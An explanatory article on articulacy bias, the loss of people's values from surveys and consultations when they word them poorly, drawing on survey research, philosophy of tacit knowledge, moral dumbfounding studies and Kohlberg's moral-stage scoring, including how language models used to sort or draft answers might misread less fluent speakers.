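# Articulacy Bias: Whether Asking People to State Their Values Favours the Well-Spoken

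## What articulacy bias is

Articulacy bias is a distortion in the results of surveys, interviews, assemblies and other procedures used to find out what people think or value. It arises when, among people who hold a value equally firmly, some are more likely to have it recorded because they state it more easily or in a style more familiar to whoever reads the answers. The term covers only views lost because of wording or style, though views go missing from public consultations for many other reasons.

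Suppose a county uses an online form with an open text box to ask residents whether software should decide who gets housing aid first. Anna and Joe both think nobody should lose a place in the queue without a chance to argue their case to a person. Anna writes, "Applicants need a right of appeal to an official who can overturn the decision." Joe writes, "not right. my sister just got a letter, who do you even talk to." A county employee sorting the answers into themes puts Anna's under "human review of decisions" and Joe's under "poor communication", because he mentions a letter and the trouble of reaching someone. The summary that goes to the council therefore counts only one of them as wanting human review, though both do.

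Nobody refused Joe a say, and the employee made a fair guess at an ambiguous sentence. Joe's view could also have been lost earlier, if he had looked at the empty box and closed the page, or typed "not right" and stopped there.

### Where people have to find the words

The county's form uses an own-words format, where participants must produce the answer themselves, in speech or writing. In a fixed-choice format, participants recognise, rate or choose among answers that others have written. If the form had offered a box to tick for "Residents should be able to appeal to a human official", Joe would probably have ticked it. Answering in one's own words also takes more time and effort than picking from a list, which alone makes people less likely to answer. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* reports that people skip own-words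 questions more often than fixed-choice ones. However, a list cannot capture views that its writers did not think of.

Discussion requires people to put their views in their own words. A mini-public is a group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who discuss an issue and give a judgment. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes one in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends on how local government should use AI and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. In such a process, a concern can be voted on only after someone words it as a proposal.

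A language model is an AI system that reads and writes text, such as the model behind a chatbot. It can read and sort thousands of answers in place of a person. It can also help participants state their views by questioning them and by drafting, editing or summarising their answers. This help is called AI-assisted articulation. One version produces a values card, a short text listing what a participant attends to when acting on a value.

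AI companies have begun using public input to decide how their models behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should act. Each participant reviewed at least five prompts, ranked four candidate answers to each, and explained the ranking in writing. OpenAI used both the rankings and the explanations. When a researcher proposed a change to the Model Spec, a language model classified the written explanations as supporting the change, refuting it or not commenting on it. A participant who cared about the point but wrote only "this one is better" would presumably have been classified as not commenting. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in this sort of feedback.

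### The definition

Take a person in group *g* who holds value *v*. The value reaches the record correctly only if the person answers, the answer expresses the value, and the reader understands it. The chance of that is

P(correct record | *g*, *v*) = *s* × *e* × *r*

where

- *s* is the chance that the person answers at all;
- *e* is the chance that an answer, once given, expresses the value in a form somebody can use;
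- *r* is the chance that the reader takes a usable answer correctly.

Each term is conditional on the one before it, so the product is exact whether or not the three are independent. The people who answer may well be more fluent than the people who skip, but the product is still exact because *e* describes only those who answered.

Articulacy bias occurs when this product differs between groups because of wording or style. The groups can be any that differ in how they speak or write, such as people with more and less schooling, speakers of different dialects, people using a first or a second language, or people with and without a stammer. The definition is comparative, so a procedure that loses half of everybody's values is bad but not biased. It is also causal, which makes it harder to apply, because a low *s*, *e* or *r* can have causes unconnected with articulacy.

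Silence is the easiest of the three losses to count. Pew Research Center's *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors* examined 30 open-ended questions that the center asked its online panel of US adults between 2018 and 2021. Between 4% and 25% of people left the box empty, depending on the question, with a median of 13%. Women, younger adults, Black and Hispanic adults and people with less formal education skipped more often. That fits articulacy bias, but people who leaned towards neither political party skipped at a median rate of 31%, against 13% for supporters of either party, which looks more like a lack of interest than difficulty finding words.

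A generation earlier, the political scientist John Geer had directly tested critics' worry that answers to own-words questions partly measure how well people can put a response together. *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* (Geer 1988) found that almost everyone answered, and that the few who did not seemed uninterested in the particular question rather than unable to answer such questions in general. This is decent evidence against reading every empty box as a failure of expression. It bears only on *s*, though, so it does not address the case of Joe, who did answer.

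Usable expression is much harder to measure. Length is a poor proxy, partly because a short answer can be usable. In the Pew data, people with a postgraduate degree wrote 107 characters on average and people with a high school diploma or less wrote 74, but there was an equally large gap between people at a computer (113) and people on a phone (80), probably largely because of the keyboard. To estimate *e* properly, a researcher would need to know what the person values before reading the answer, which nobody can observe directly. In practice, researchers can compare the answer with a second record or ask for the person's own verdict. *AI and My Values* (2026) used both methods. Participants saw two charts of their own values, one from a standard questionnaire and one that a language model had inferred from their chats, without being told which was which, and 75% preferred the questionnaire's.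 Some of them pointed out that their chats had covered only small parts of their lives. A value that never came up in conversation is missing from the record for a reason that has little to do with fluency.

The last factor, *r*, belongs to the reader. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) discuss it in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* for the Habermas Machine, a system of language models that drafts a statement of common ground from a group's written opinions. One of its models uses each participant's written opinion to predict how they would rank the candidate statements. If the model misreads people who struggle to articulate their views, they argue, the outcome may tilt towards the more articulate, much as a confusing ballot can disadvantage the voters it confuses. They add that models may predict less accurately for people who communicate most naturally in non-standard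 English or in other languages. They present this as a risk and do not estimate the size of any tilt in their system.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) estimates the bias for a different task, choosing remedies for US consumers' financial complaints. Two language models rewrote the complaints in 36 styles, varying the writer's apparent age, type of area, education and social class, with an instruction to keep every fact. Three AI systems then chose a remedy. On 1,000 complaints held back for the final test, the styles of older, college-educated and better-off writers did slightly better, but no gap in the rate of monetary remedies exceeded half a percentage point. Individual decisions varied much more, with two versions of the same complaint getting different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. Priest broke this variation down for one system and found that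 style effects consistent across both rewriting models accounted for about 1.6% of it. Most of the rest came from which model had done the rewriting, particular turns of phrase, the order of the answer options and randomness.

Noise of that sort lowers *r* for everyone. Bias is the part that runs in one direction, and in this experiment it was small. The result has limited implications for values, however, because the rewriting models were meant to keep all the facts in every version, which holds *e* close to 1. Joe's case was different because half of his thought was missing from the page.

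### What the losses do to a total

Small differences at each step multiply. In a hypothetical example with two groups of 500 people, *s*, *e* and *r* are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95 in the more articulate group and 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 in the other. Every rate in the second group is more than three quarters of its counterpart in the first, yet the product is only about half as large. In this example, 20% of the first group and 80% of the second hold some view X, and answers that fail at any step drop out.

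| | More articulate group | Less articulate group | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Holders of X | 100 (20%) | 400 (80%) | 500 (50%) |
| *s* × *e* × *r* | 0.77 | 0.39 | |
| Correct records | 385 | 196 | 581 |
| Correct records of X | 77 | 157 | 234 (40%) |

Half the population holds X, but only about 40% is recorded as holding it, so an even split looks like a clear majority against X. The recorded share is still about 40% if misread answers are counted as the opposite view instead of being dropped.

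When failed answers drop out, articulacy bias distorts the total only if the more and less articulate groups disagree about X. If X is equally common in both groups, the less articulate group loses more answers, but it loses supporters and opponents in the same proportion, so the recorded share matches the true one. The bias can therefore be severe without changing the headline percentage. If misread answers count for the other side instead, the recorded share moves towards 50%, and it moves further in the group that readers misread more.

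There may still be a problem, because each member of the second group has a 39% chance of a correct record, compared with 77% in the first, more articulate group. Many procedures also produce a list of considerations instead of a percentage, so what matters is whether a point appears at all. Suppose only two people hold a certain concern, and their chances of having it recorded correctly are independent. The concern has a 95% chance of appearing in the record if both belong to the more articulate group, but a 63% chance if both belong to the other.

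Survey researchers' standard correction for unequal response is reweighting. The analyst knows that each group makes up half the population, so each of the 385 records from the first group counts as 1.3 people and each of the 196 from the second as 2.55. This brings the share of X back to exactly 50%. Reweighting works in the example because the 196 records are a fair sample of the second group's 500 people, with X at 80% in both.

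Without that assumption, reweighting fails. Suppose that within the less articulate group, people who hold X find their view harder to word than those who reject it, so that their chance of a correct record is 0.35 rather than 0.56. The group still yields 196 records, but only 140 of them, or 71%, now favour X, and reweighting puts overall support for X at 46% instead of 50%. The group sizes and response rates are the same as before, so the analyst cannot tell from them that anything is wrong.

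Surveys do sometimes lose more answers from people who hold one opinion than from people who hold another. The political scientist Adam Berinsky found, in US election survey data from 1992, that some opponents of school integration hid a socially unacceptable opinion behind "don't know", so polls overstated support for government efforts to integrate schools. His correction also predicted the result of New York's 1989 mayoral election better than the raw pre-election polls did. These respondents were discreet rather than inarticulate, but missing answers distort the results in the same way whatever the reason for them. Analysts often remove "not sure" answers from the data, which Krell, in *Silent Identities*, identifies as a possible source of bias. Removing them is harmless only if the people who give them resemble those who don't.

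Reweighting also requires numerical data. Counting each of 196 written answers two and a half times does not reveal the other 304 people's reasons.

### What it is not

*Silent Voices* (Berinsky, 2004) describes a partly overlapping problem, "exclusion bias", which is the loss of the preferences of people who say they do not know where they stand. Articulacy bias is narrower in that it requires a particular cause, but it also includes people whose answers were misread. The cause matters in practice because help with wording does nothing for a person who was never invited or who has no opinion to word.

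**Unequal turnout.** Some groups are missing because they never took part. Assemblies take a lot of time, and Tessler and colleagues note that groups with more time, better coordination or more knowledge of the process can end up over-represented. The factor *s* applies only once a participant has been asked the question. OpenAI's survey is harder to classify. It admitted only people who could read English, though they could write their justifications in their native language, and OpenAI acknowledges that this rule introduced selection bias. The rule excludes a Kenyan who reads only Swahili, even one who could explain a view forcefully in that language. This is a turnout problem because the barrier is reading the question, not stating a value. A rule that participants must *write* in English would have been different, because people with weak written English could have taken part but their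 views would have been recorded badly.

A person may have nothing to record because they lack information. Althaus, in *Opinion Polls, Information Effects and Political Equality*, found that ill-informed respondents choose "no opinion" more often and otherwise answer more randomly. Since informed people also tend to be affluent, polls can overstate how widespread economically conservative opinion is. This pattern looks just like articulacy bias from the outside. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, quote a respondent who had answered "don't know" about keeping the US federal estate tax. Asked again without that option, the respondent complained of having "no idea at all". The forced choice produced a false record, because "don't know" was this person's correct answer.

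But the same respondent may have had a firm view on whether rich families should pass on their wealth untaxed, and not have connected it with the words "estate tax". In that case, the wording of the question has hidden a value the respondent holds. Researchers can check for this by describing a situation instead of naming a policy or principle. Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026), in *LKValues*, used both direct questions and scenarios when they surveyed 205 Sri Lankans about their values. If a person shrugs at the term but readily answers the scenario, ignorance of the subject is unlikely to explain the shrug.

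People can have a view, and the words for it, and still lack the confidence to give it because they think it is not their place. According to a 2023 article on an LSE blog, roughly 11% of answers over sixty years to a standard US survey question about the country's most important problem were "don't know" or "no opinion", about three times the share that named health care. The article connects these answers with low income. *The Willingness to State an Opinion* (Laurison, 2015) explains the link through the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of political competence, the sense that one is a legitimate producer of political opinions. Lower-income people said "don't know" more often even in surveys, where taking part takes little effort.

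A cleaner who argues fluently about rents at home may tell an interviewer "I wouldn't know about that." If the cleaner gives the same reply when offered a list of ready-made answers, something other than finding words was the obstacle. If the cleaner picks an answer from the list, the likelier explanation is a fear of putting it badly, which is articulacy bias acting through *s*. In practice the two obstacles will often occur together, and a single interview cannot separate them.

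**Testimonial injustice** is the philosopher Miranda Fricker's name for the wrong done when prejudice leads a hearer to believe a speaker less than the speaker deserves. *Testimonial Injustice*, a chapter of Fricker's book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), treats it as a matter of social power. The central case is prejudice about identity, where the hearer believes someone less because of who that person is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* retells Fricker's best-known example, from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Ripley was involved in the disappearance of her fiancé Dickie. Her evidence is that Ripley has the rings Dickie had promised never to take off. Dickie's father, Herbert Greenleaf, dismisses this as female intuition.

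Fetterolf and Hall, in *Hermeneutical Injustice and Form of Expression Bias*, argue that a hearer can judge a speaker's credibility by style and ignore the content. They call this "form of expression bias", and hold that it need not follow the speaker's identity, though it may come from identity prejudice. Greenleaf, for example, may have dismissed Marge because of her sex or because of her way of talking. In principle, one could find out by having a man say Marge's words. If Greenleaf listened to him, the prejudice was about identity. One could also have Marge speak in the clipped manner of a detective, and if Greenleaf then listened to her, it was about style.

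Even a pure prejudice against style is not quite articulacy bias, because it affects the weight the hearer gives to the record rather than the record itself. Greenleaf understands what Marge suspects, and he would have ignored it even if a clerk had written it down accurately. Fetterolf and Hall's example from international development is a borderline case. Local people often evaluate an aid project by telling stories, which programme staff discount as "anecdotal". If the staff report what the stories said before setting it aside, readers of the report can at least object. If they leave the stories out, *r* has fallen for everyone who talks that way, and the discount has become articulacy bias.

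Fricker's other concept is **hermeneutical injustice**, set out in the article *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation* (Fricker, 2006). It occurs when a society lacks shared concepts for an experience because the people who have that experience had too little part in shaping the society's concepts. Carmita Wood left a job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor sexually harassed her. When she claimed unemployment benefit, an official asked why she had quit. She could say only that the reasons were "personal", and the official turned the claim down. The term "sexual harassment" did not exist until a women's group at Cornell coined it after hearing Wood's story.

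Formally, this is a failure of *e*. The best reason not to count it as articulacy bias is that a more eloquent person in Wood's place would also have lacked the term. Eloquence might still have helped, since a practised speaker could have described the professor's conduct act by act without a general name for it. Wood did tell the group what had happened, which suggests that she understood much of it and that part of the difficulty was in saying it to an official. The missing concept and the difficulty of speaking both contributed to the damage, and no one can now say how much each contributed.

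Articulacy bias can also occur when a group has its own concepts and outsiders do not know them. Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, discusses the objection that Fricker's account leaves this situation out. The speaker expresses the value well but the listener cannot follow, so the loss falls on *r*. This counts as articulacy bias if the listener would have understood the same thought in their own vocabulary.

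Shared concepts can also favour some views over others even when everyone understands each other. *Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation* (Pottle, 2024) gives the example of capital punishment in the United States. The argument that courts may execute innocent people has gained ground without challenging the assumption that punishment is about retribution. Someone who rejects retribution itself has to argue against what most listeners take for granted. Even if a clerk recorded both arguments faithfully, the argument against retribution would persuade fewer people, however well its supporters spoke.

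## Whether people hold values they cannot put into words

The definition of articulacy bias assumes that Joe already wanted a human review of decisions when he opened the county's form. If he did, the summary left out a value he held. But perhaps he was only annoyed about his sister's letter, and would have come to want a right of appeal once somebody mentioned one. In that case there was no such value for the form to miss, and an interviewer who got him to ask for appeals would have helped create the demand.

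We can't tell from Joe's few words which it was. The question is easier to consider when we can also see how someone acts. Suppose Denise works in a nursing home. For years she has let residents button their own shirts, though it takes fifteen minutes and puts her behind. She knocks on open doors and waits for an answer. When a researcher asks what matters to her at work, she says, "You treat people how you'd want to be treated." Most of her colleagues, including the ones who pull residents' arms through the sleeves, say the same.

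Denise may have a definite value that she can't yet describe well. Alternatively, the words she settles on may partly determine what the value is. Or she may, on many questions, have no settled value until somebody asks.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the best-known argument that people can have knowledge they cannot state. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). His example was that people can pick out an acquaintance's face from a crowd of thousands but usually cannot say how they recognise it.

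Polanyi considered the objection that a witness who cannot describe a suspect may only have lacked the means to do so, since the same witness can put together a likeness from a police collection of pictured noses and chins. He replied that the witness knew the face before seeing the pictures, and that matching a remembered nose to a pictured one is another skill the witness cannot explain.

He thought that skilled people rely on many details without attending to them, and that attending to them can spoil the performance, as when a pianist starts thinking about individual fingers. He extended this to morality, holding that people take a moral teaching to heart when they stop attending to it and start judging other things by it. Denise would then know what respect requires in roughly the way a cyclist knows how to stay upright.

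Denise's conduct is good evidence that she holds some such value, because she acts this way consistently and at some sacrifice to herself, but it does not show which value she holds. Letting people do their own buttons is consistent with caring about their independence, their dignity or the stiffness of their fingers. These values would lead her to act differently only in particular cases, such as when a resident is ashamed of fumbling and asks for help, or when a physiotherapist says that buttoning does the fingers no good. If Denise is already disposed to act one way rather than another in those cases, there is a fact about what she values that a description can get right.

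The helper then works like the police artist, showing her cases and descriptions, seeing which ones she recognises, and drafting a statement of her values from those. A bad draft is a mistake about what she values, and her later conduct could reveal it. A helper could in principle be neutral, but would still be limited to the descriptions available, as the artist is limited to the facial features in the collection.

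The comparison is imperfect because nobody can check a draft against Denise's value the way the police can eventually check the likeness against the suspect. Also, not every steady habit is a value. A strict supervisor may have drilled Denise in her first job, and she might drop the routine without regret if the rules changed. Polanyi's argument shows that failing to state something is poor evidence of not having it, but it does not show that every regular pattern in a person's conduct is a moral commitment.

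### Descriptions that change what they describe

The philosopher Charles Taylor offered a way to tell a commitment from a habit or a liking. In "What Is Human Agency?" (1977), he started from Harry Frankfurt's idea that people have desires about their own desires, and distinguished two ways of evaluating desires. In weak evaluation, a person asks only which option they want more. Someone choosing between a holiday in the north and one in the south, for example, need not think less of the wish they give up. In strong evaluation, a person judges the desires themselves as worthy or unworthy, using contrasts such as courageous and cowardly. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (Meijer, 2018) treats strong evaluation as Taylor's central concept.

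The same decision can involve either kind. In one of Taylor's examples, a person trying to eat less may reason that cake now means worse health and fewer pleasures later, which is weighing one want against another. Or the person may see giving in to every craving as degrading. By this test, Denise has a value if she would think less of herself for hurrying a resident, and only a preference if she would just enjoy the morning less.

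Taylor linked strong evaluation closely to language. He wrote that the strong evaluator has an articulacy about preferences that the "simple weigher" of wants lacks. Taken strictly, this would mean that Denise has less moral depth because she has fewer words for her values. But in *Sources of the Self* (1989), Taylor allows that people can live by a sense of the good that they have never spelled out, and that ritual, music and stories can express it as well as definitions can.

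His more disruptive claim, made in the 1977 essay, is that people begin with a confused or half-formed sense of what matters, and that putting it into words "does not leave its object unchanged". Suppose a helper suggests to Denise that what she cares about is *independence*, and she agrees. The next week a resident with a tremor asks her to do his buttons, and she encourages him to try first. If the helper had suggested *dignity*, she might have agreed to that too, and then done the buttons at once to spare him embarrassment. Both words fitted everything she had done before the conversation. The conversation made her value more definite, and the helper's choice of word decided the direction.

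Taylor held that descriptions can be truthful or self-deceiving. "Denise likes a quiet life", for example, would be false of someone who keeps getting into trouble for running late. He also rejected the idea that people create their values by choosing them. Jean-Paul Sartre had described a young man torn between staying with his mother and joining the Free French forces. Taylor replied that the young man faces a dilemma only because both claims bind him before he chooses.

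If this is right, finding words for Denise's values could help her. Charles Taylor's *Sources of the Self* argues that a good formulation brings people closer to what they care about and makes it motivate them more. With the right words, Denise might argue with her manager about time targets instead of quietly missing them. But no helper can be neutral, because several descriptions fit her and the choice among them has consequences. Moral graph elicitation, an interview method that produces values cards, draws on Taylor's work.

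A defender of the simpler view could say that only Denise's *beliefs* about her value changed. On this view, she was already disposed to treat the man with the tremor in a certain way, and the helper's word led her to act differently. Her case cannot settle the question, because she cannot live through both conversations. Researchers could get closer to an answer by randomly giving similar carers one of two descriptions, both of which fit their past conduct, and observing what they do months later. If the groups differed at first but later behaved alike, the description had probably masked an existing disposition. A lasting difference would favour Taylor's view.

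### Values put together on the spot

In his 1991 article "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?", the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff observed that researchers who elicit values make very different assumptions about what people have in their heads. At one extreme, they assume that people have an answer ready for any question, so the only problem is to ask clearly. At the other, they assume that people have a few basic values and must work out everything else when asked. Between these extremes, they assume that people have stable but partial views, too incomplete to answer the question. Researchers who assume too much will treat a guess as a precise answer, and those who assume too little risk talking people out of opinions they really had.

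The case for construction rests largely on experiments in which the way a question is asked changes the answer. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews cases where logically equivalent questions produce systematically different answers. In the classic case, people choose between two bets and also put a price on each. Many choose the bet with a good chance of a small prize, yet put a higher price on the bet with a small chance of a large one. If they had a fixed ranking in mind, their choices and prices should agree.

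It does not follow that people have no values. Someone who wavers between two bets may have no doubt about whether to cheat a friend. Fischhoff expected people to have worked-out values on matters that are familiar, that affect them, that others discuss openly and that bear directly on action. Denise's mornings meet most of these conditions, so it would be odd to say that she makes up her concern for residents when the researcher arrives. But she may be firm about shirts and still have no settled view on whether homes should fit motion sensors in bedrooms, which would prevent some falls but record when residents get up at night.

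She has no view on the sensors, so a helper has to help her form one. This means giving her the main considerations on each side and leaving the answer open if she remains undecided.

If a person has no settled view, articulacy bias has nothing to distort, but there can still be an inequality. An articulate person may have had years of conversation in which to form a view, while Denise gets twenty minutes with whoever is asking. They have had unequal chances to *develop* a value, and better transcription would not change that.

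### When people's reasons run out

Psychologists have tried to directly observe convictions that people cannot give reasons for. In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) gave that name to the state of stubbornly keeping a moral judgment, with some puzzlement, after failing to find support for it. They interviewed about 30 students at the University of Virginia. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the interviews used three stories and two requests to do something unpleasant but harmless, such as drinking juice after the experimenter had dipped a sterilised cockroach in it.

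The best-known story is about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. The interviewer challenged every objection, mostly by pointing out that nobody was harmed. The share of students who said the pair had done nothing wrong rose from 20% at the start to 32% at the end. The rest still disapproved, and many people in this position said they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. Jonathan Haidt took this as evidence that moral judgments come from quick intuitions and that people find reasons afterwards.

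If Haidt is right, people can hold convictions they cannot defend. But his finding also poses a problem for the idea of articulacy bias, because it suggests that people who cannot explain a conviction may have only a feeling, with no reason for a helper to draw out.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argued that most of these students had reasons and had stopped giving them. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable the story's assurances were, from 0 to 100. The claim that there would be no bad consequences averaged 20. They then interviewed 28 other students, of whom 21 disapproved. These 21 picked an average of about two reasons from a list of five before the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur, and 0.28 afterwards. Fifteen of them said at some point that they had no strong reason. Yet none changed their verdict,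 and all 21 still did not believe that the story would end without bad consequences. When the interviewers pointed out the inconsistency, most said that they had felt pressed to answer as if the act were harmless, though about a third could not explain it.

Six students' answers bear directly on Denise. The students had started with bare statements such as "It's immoral", which looked like feelings with nothing behind them. But when asked a single follow-up question, all six explained that the act broke a rule they held.

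In a third study, with 53 students, Royzman and colleagues excluded everyone who doubted that the act was harmless or thought breaking a moral norm is wrong even when nobody suffers. That left 14 people, four of whom disapproved of Julie and Mark. After further interviews, only one of the four still condemned the act and could not reconcile this with his other answers. The resulting rate of one in 53 somewhat overstates their case, because it includes the 39 excluded students, who could never have counted as dumbfounded.

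McHugh, McGann and colleagues objected in *Reasons or Rationalisations* that agreeing with a reason does not show that a person judged because of it. A man who turns down a swim because he can't be bothered may also agree that the beach is crowded. They therefore excluded only participants who both agreed with a principle and had earlier mentioned it in their own words. They also tested whether people who condemned Julie and Mark for risking harm applied the same standard to boxing and contact sports. In their largest study, with 502 people recruited online, the rate of dumbfounding depended on which participants they counted.

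| People left out of the count | People remaining | Said "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason" |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 502 | 88 (18%) |
| Anyone who agreed with a principle | 84 | 9 (11%) |
| Only those who agreed with one and also stated it | 294 | 52 (18%) |
| As above, but harm counts only if applied to sports too | 345 | 69 (20%) |

Some people still count as dumbfounded under every rule, although no interviewer followed up their answers as Royzman and colleagues had done. Under the stricter tests, people are credited with a reason only if they write it unprompted, so anyone who holds a reason but words it badly will look dumbfounded. This articulacy bias in the measure is a serious flaw for the present question. The test with sports is not much better, since a person can accept broken noses in a boxing ring and object to damage within a family without being inconsistent.

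But McHugh and colleagues were right that ticking a box is weak evidence too, because people agree with principles that they don't use in their own judgements. Of the 125 people who said that Julie and Mark did nothing wrong, 66 had agreed with one of the principles that supposedly explained why others condemned them.

Replications have put the rate well below 68%. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017) reported new interviews in which people admitted having no reasons in 17% of cases and said only "it's wrong" in 9%. The effect also appears outside Western student samples. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, gave four dilemmas to 181 Indian participants, and 49% admitted at least once that they had no reason. More of them were dumbfounded by pushing a man off a bridge to save five people (26%) than by incest (18%), so disgust at a taboo cannot fully explain the effect.

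*Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* offers a more promising explanation. It proposes that people lack reasons for whatever they learned to call wrong without anyone discussing it. Denise may have learned her work this way, by watching an older colleague who never explained it. How the question is asked also matters. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were less often at a loss for reasons when asked to justify a judgment about the *person* who did something harmless but offensive than one about the act. A researcher might learn more by asking Denise what she thinks of the colleague who pulls at sleeves than by asking what she values.

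### When looking for reasons changes the answer

Encouraging people to search harder for their reasons can lead them to act on guesses. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked why they did something, people tend to give the causes that seem plausible to them. They may be right about what they like or value and still be guessing at the reasons.

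In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate brands of strawberry jam. Those who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert ratings than those who just tasted and rated. In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups agreed less with expert opinion than students who did neither.

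Expert opinion is a doubtful standard for judging people's choice of jam, and even more doubtful for judging their values. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, therefore used participants' own later satisfaction. They showed 43 women students two art posters, a Monet and a Van Gogh, and three humorous posters. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the experimenter then threw the sheets away. The others wrote about their choice of university and career plans. Everyone then picked a poster to take home. Of the students who had not written about the posters, 20 of 21 took an art poster, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. When the researchers telephoned about three weeks later, the students who had written reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

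Wilson and colleagues suggest that the students could easily put the good points of the cat posters into words, but not the appeal of a Monet. In their account, students wrote what they could, adopted the opinion it implied, and regretted their choice once the reasons had faded. The first part has good support, because the attitude expressed in the written reasons matched the students' ratings almost perfectly. The explanation of the regret is less certain, because nobody recorded what the students thought beforehand, and those who wrote reasons but still took an art poster were also somewhat less satisfied than the comparison group.

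Writing reasons changed the ratings most among students with the least art education. Those who didn't write reasons rated the art posters 7.4 out of 9 on average and the humorous ones 3.6. Those who did preferred the humorous posters, rating them 6.1 and the art posters 5.6. Students who had taken more art courses preferred the art posters whether or not they wrote reasons. Only 35 students reported their art education, and the difference between the more and less educated was at the edge of statistical significance. If the pattern holds for values, asking people to answer in their own words may replace the views of those who lack the vocabulary with whatever is easiest to say, which is worse than missing those views, while leaving the views of practised speakers unchanged.

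Denise's concern for her residents is very different from a preference among posters, and she knows far more about nursing homes than the students knew about painting. Dewey's *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious* reviews a 2023 book in which Ben Newell and David Shanks argue that much of the evidence for unconscious influences on judgment does not replicate. The poster and jam studies had samples of 43 and 49, so their results are better read as a warning about what can happen than as an estimate of how often it does.

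The research also suggests a gentler way of asking. Wilson and colleagues note that people who attend to their feelings without trying to explain them do not show the same disruption. Denise could describe a morning that went well and one that left her ashamed. A helper could look for what the two stories have in common, so she would not have to explain her values herself.

### What no helper can avoid

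In the poster study, a blank box with the word "why" above it was also enough to influence the students' answers. No interviewer proposed any reasons, and the students believed that nobody would read what they wrote. If putting a value into words changes it, leaving Denise alone with the form is not a neutral alternative to helping her, because her cliché may itself shape how she thinks about the work.

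Human helpers bring their own vocabulary. A chaplain might hear dignity in Denise's stories, a physiotherapist independence, and a union organiser a protest against understaffing. A language model will also propose some words before others, depending on its training and instructions. Whichever helper she has, Denise's value changes somewhat when she accepts a description of it.

A helper who offers Denise a single polished sentence chooses between *independence* and *dignity* for her. It is better to offer both words and then ask about the man with the tremor, so that she can see the choice. Asking again a few weeks later would also help, because a description that merely sounded good may no longer seem right to her.

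Taylor's view also affects what counts as a correct record in the definition of articulacy bias. If Denise's value is not fully definite before she finds words for it, several records could be correct. "She likes a quiet life" would still be wrong, and so would a summary that grouped her with the colleagues who pull at sleeves.

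## Answering in one's own words compared with choosing among answers

Suppose the researcher had asked Denise to choose from five sentences about care work instead of asking what matters to her, and one was "Residents should do for themselves whatever they still can, even when it slows me down." She might have picked it at once, and her years of waiting while residents did up their own shirt buttons would suggest that the list had revealed a value the open question missed. But a colleague who pulls at residents' sleeves to hurry them might have picked the same sentence because it sounded kind, and the researcher would have recorded a value that the colleague does not act on.

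Psychologists call answering in one's own words "production" and choosing among answers "recognition". Recognition is usually easier. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, give the example of a telephone number from ten years ago, which is hard to recall but easier to pick out of a list of five. If people do much better when they only have to recognise an answer, some who seemed to lack a view may have had one but struggled to put it into words. The longest-running comparison of the two comes from research on moral development.

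### Scoring the reasons people give

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg studied how moral thinking changes with age by asking people about short dilemmas. In the best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz has a wife who is dying of cancer. A druggist has a drug that might save her but charges ten times what it costs him to make, and Heinz can raise only half the price. The interviewer asks whether Heinz should steal the drug and why, then asks follow-up questions, such as whether he should steal it for a stranger.

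Scorers placed each person's justification at one of six stages, regardless of whether the person was for or against stealing. At Stage 2 people reason from someone's personal interests, so Heinz should steal because he needs his wife, or should not because he would go to prison. At Stage 4 they appeal to the law and the need for social order. At Stages 5 and 6, which Kohlberg called postconventional, they judge the law itself by principles that any society ought to respect. Scorers using the final manual, published in 1987, worked through four levels of classification, each removing more of the subject matter, until only the abstract form of the reasoning was left.

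Under this system, someone who says "He should take it, she's dying" gets little credit, even if they would agree on reflection that a right to life comes before a right to property. The interviewer's follow-up questions are supposed to draw out this reasoning, but the person still has to put it into words. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (2000) called this requirement a "verbal constraint" in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research*, because the scoring credited people only with what they could explain. They think it is one reason why scorers so rarely found Stages 5 and 6 anywhere.

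The psychologist John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries in 1985. Researchers had found the early and middle stages of moral reasoning almost everywhere. They had found some postconventional reasoning in most urban and middle-class populations, but none in tribal or village societies. Snarey thought the scoring was partly to blame, because the manual's examples of principled reasoning leaned heavily on Western philosophy. One interviewee from an Israeli kibbutz argued that the community, not the druggist, should control the drug, so that everybody in need could have it. The manual had no example that scorers could match to this principle about how a society should distribute medicine.

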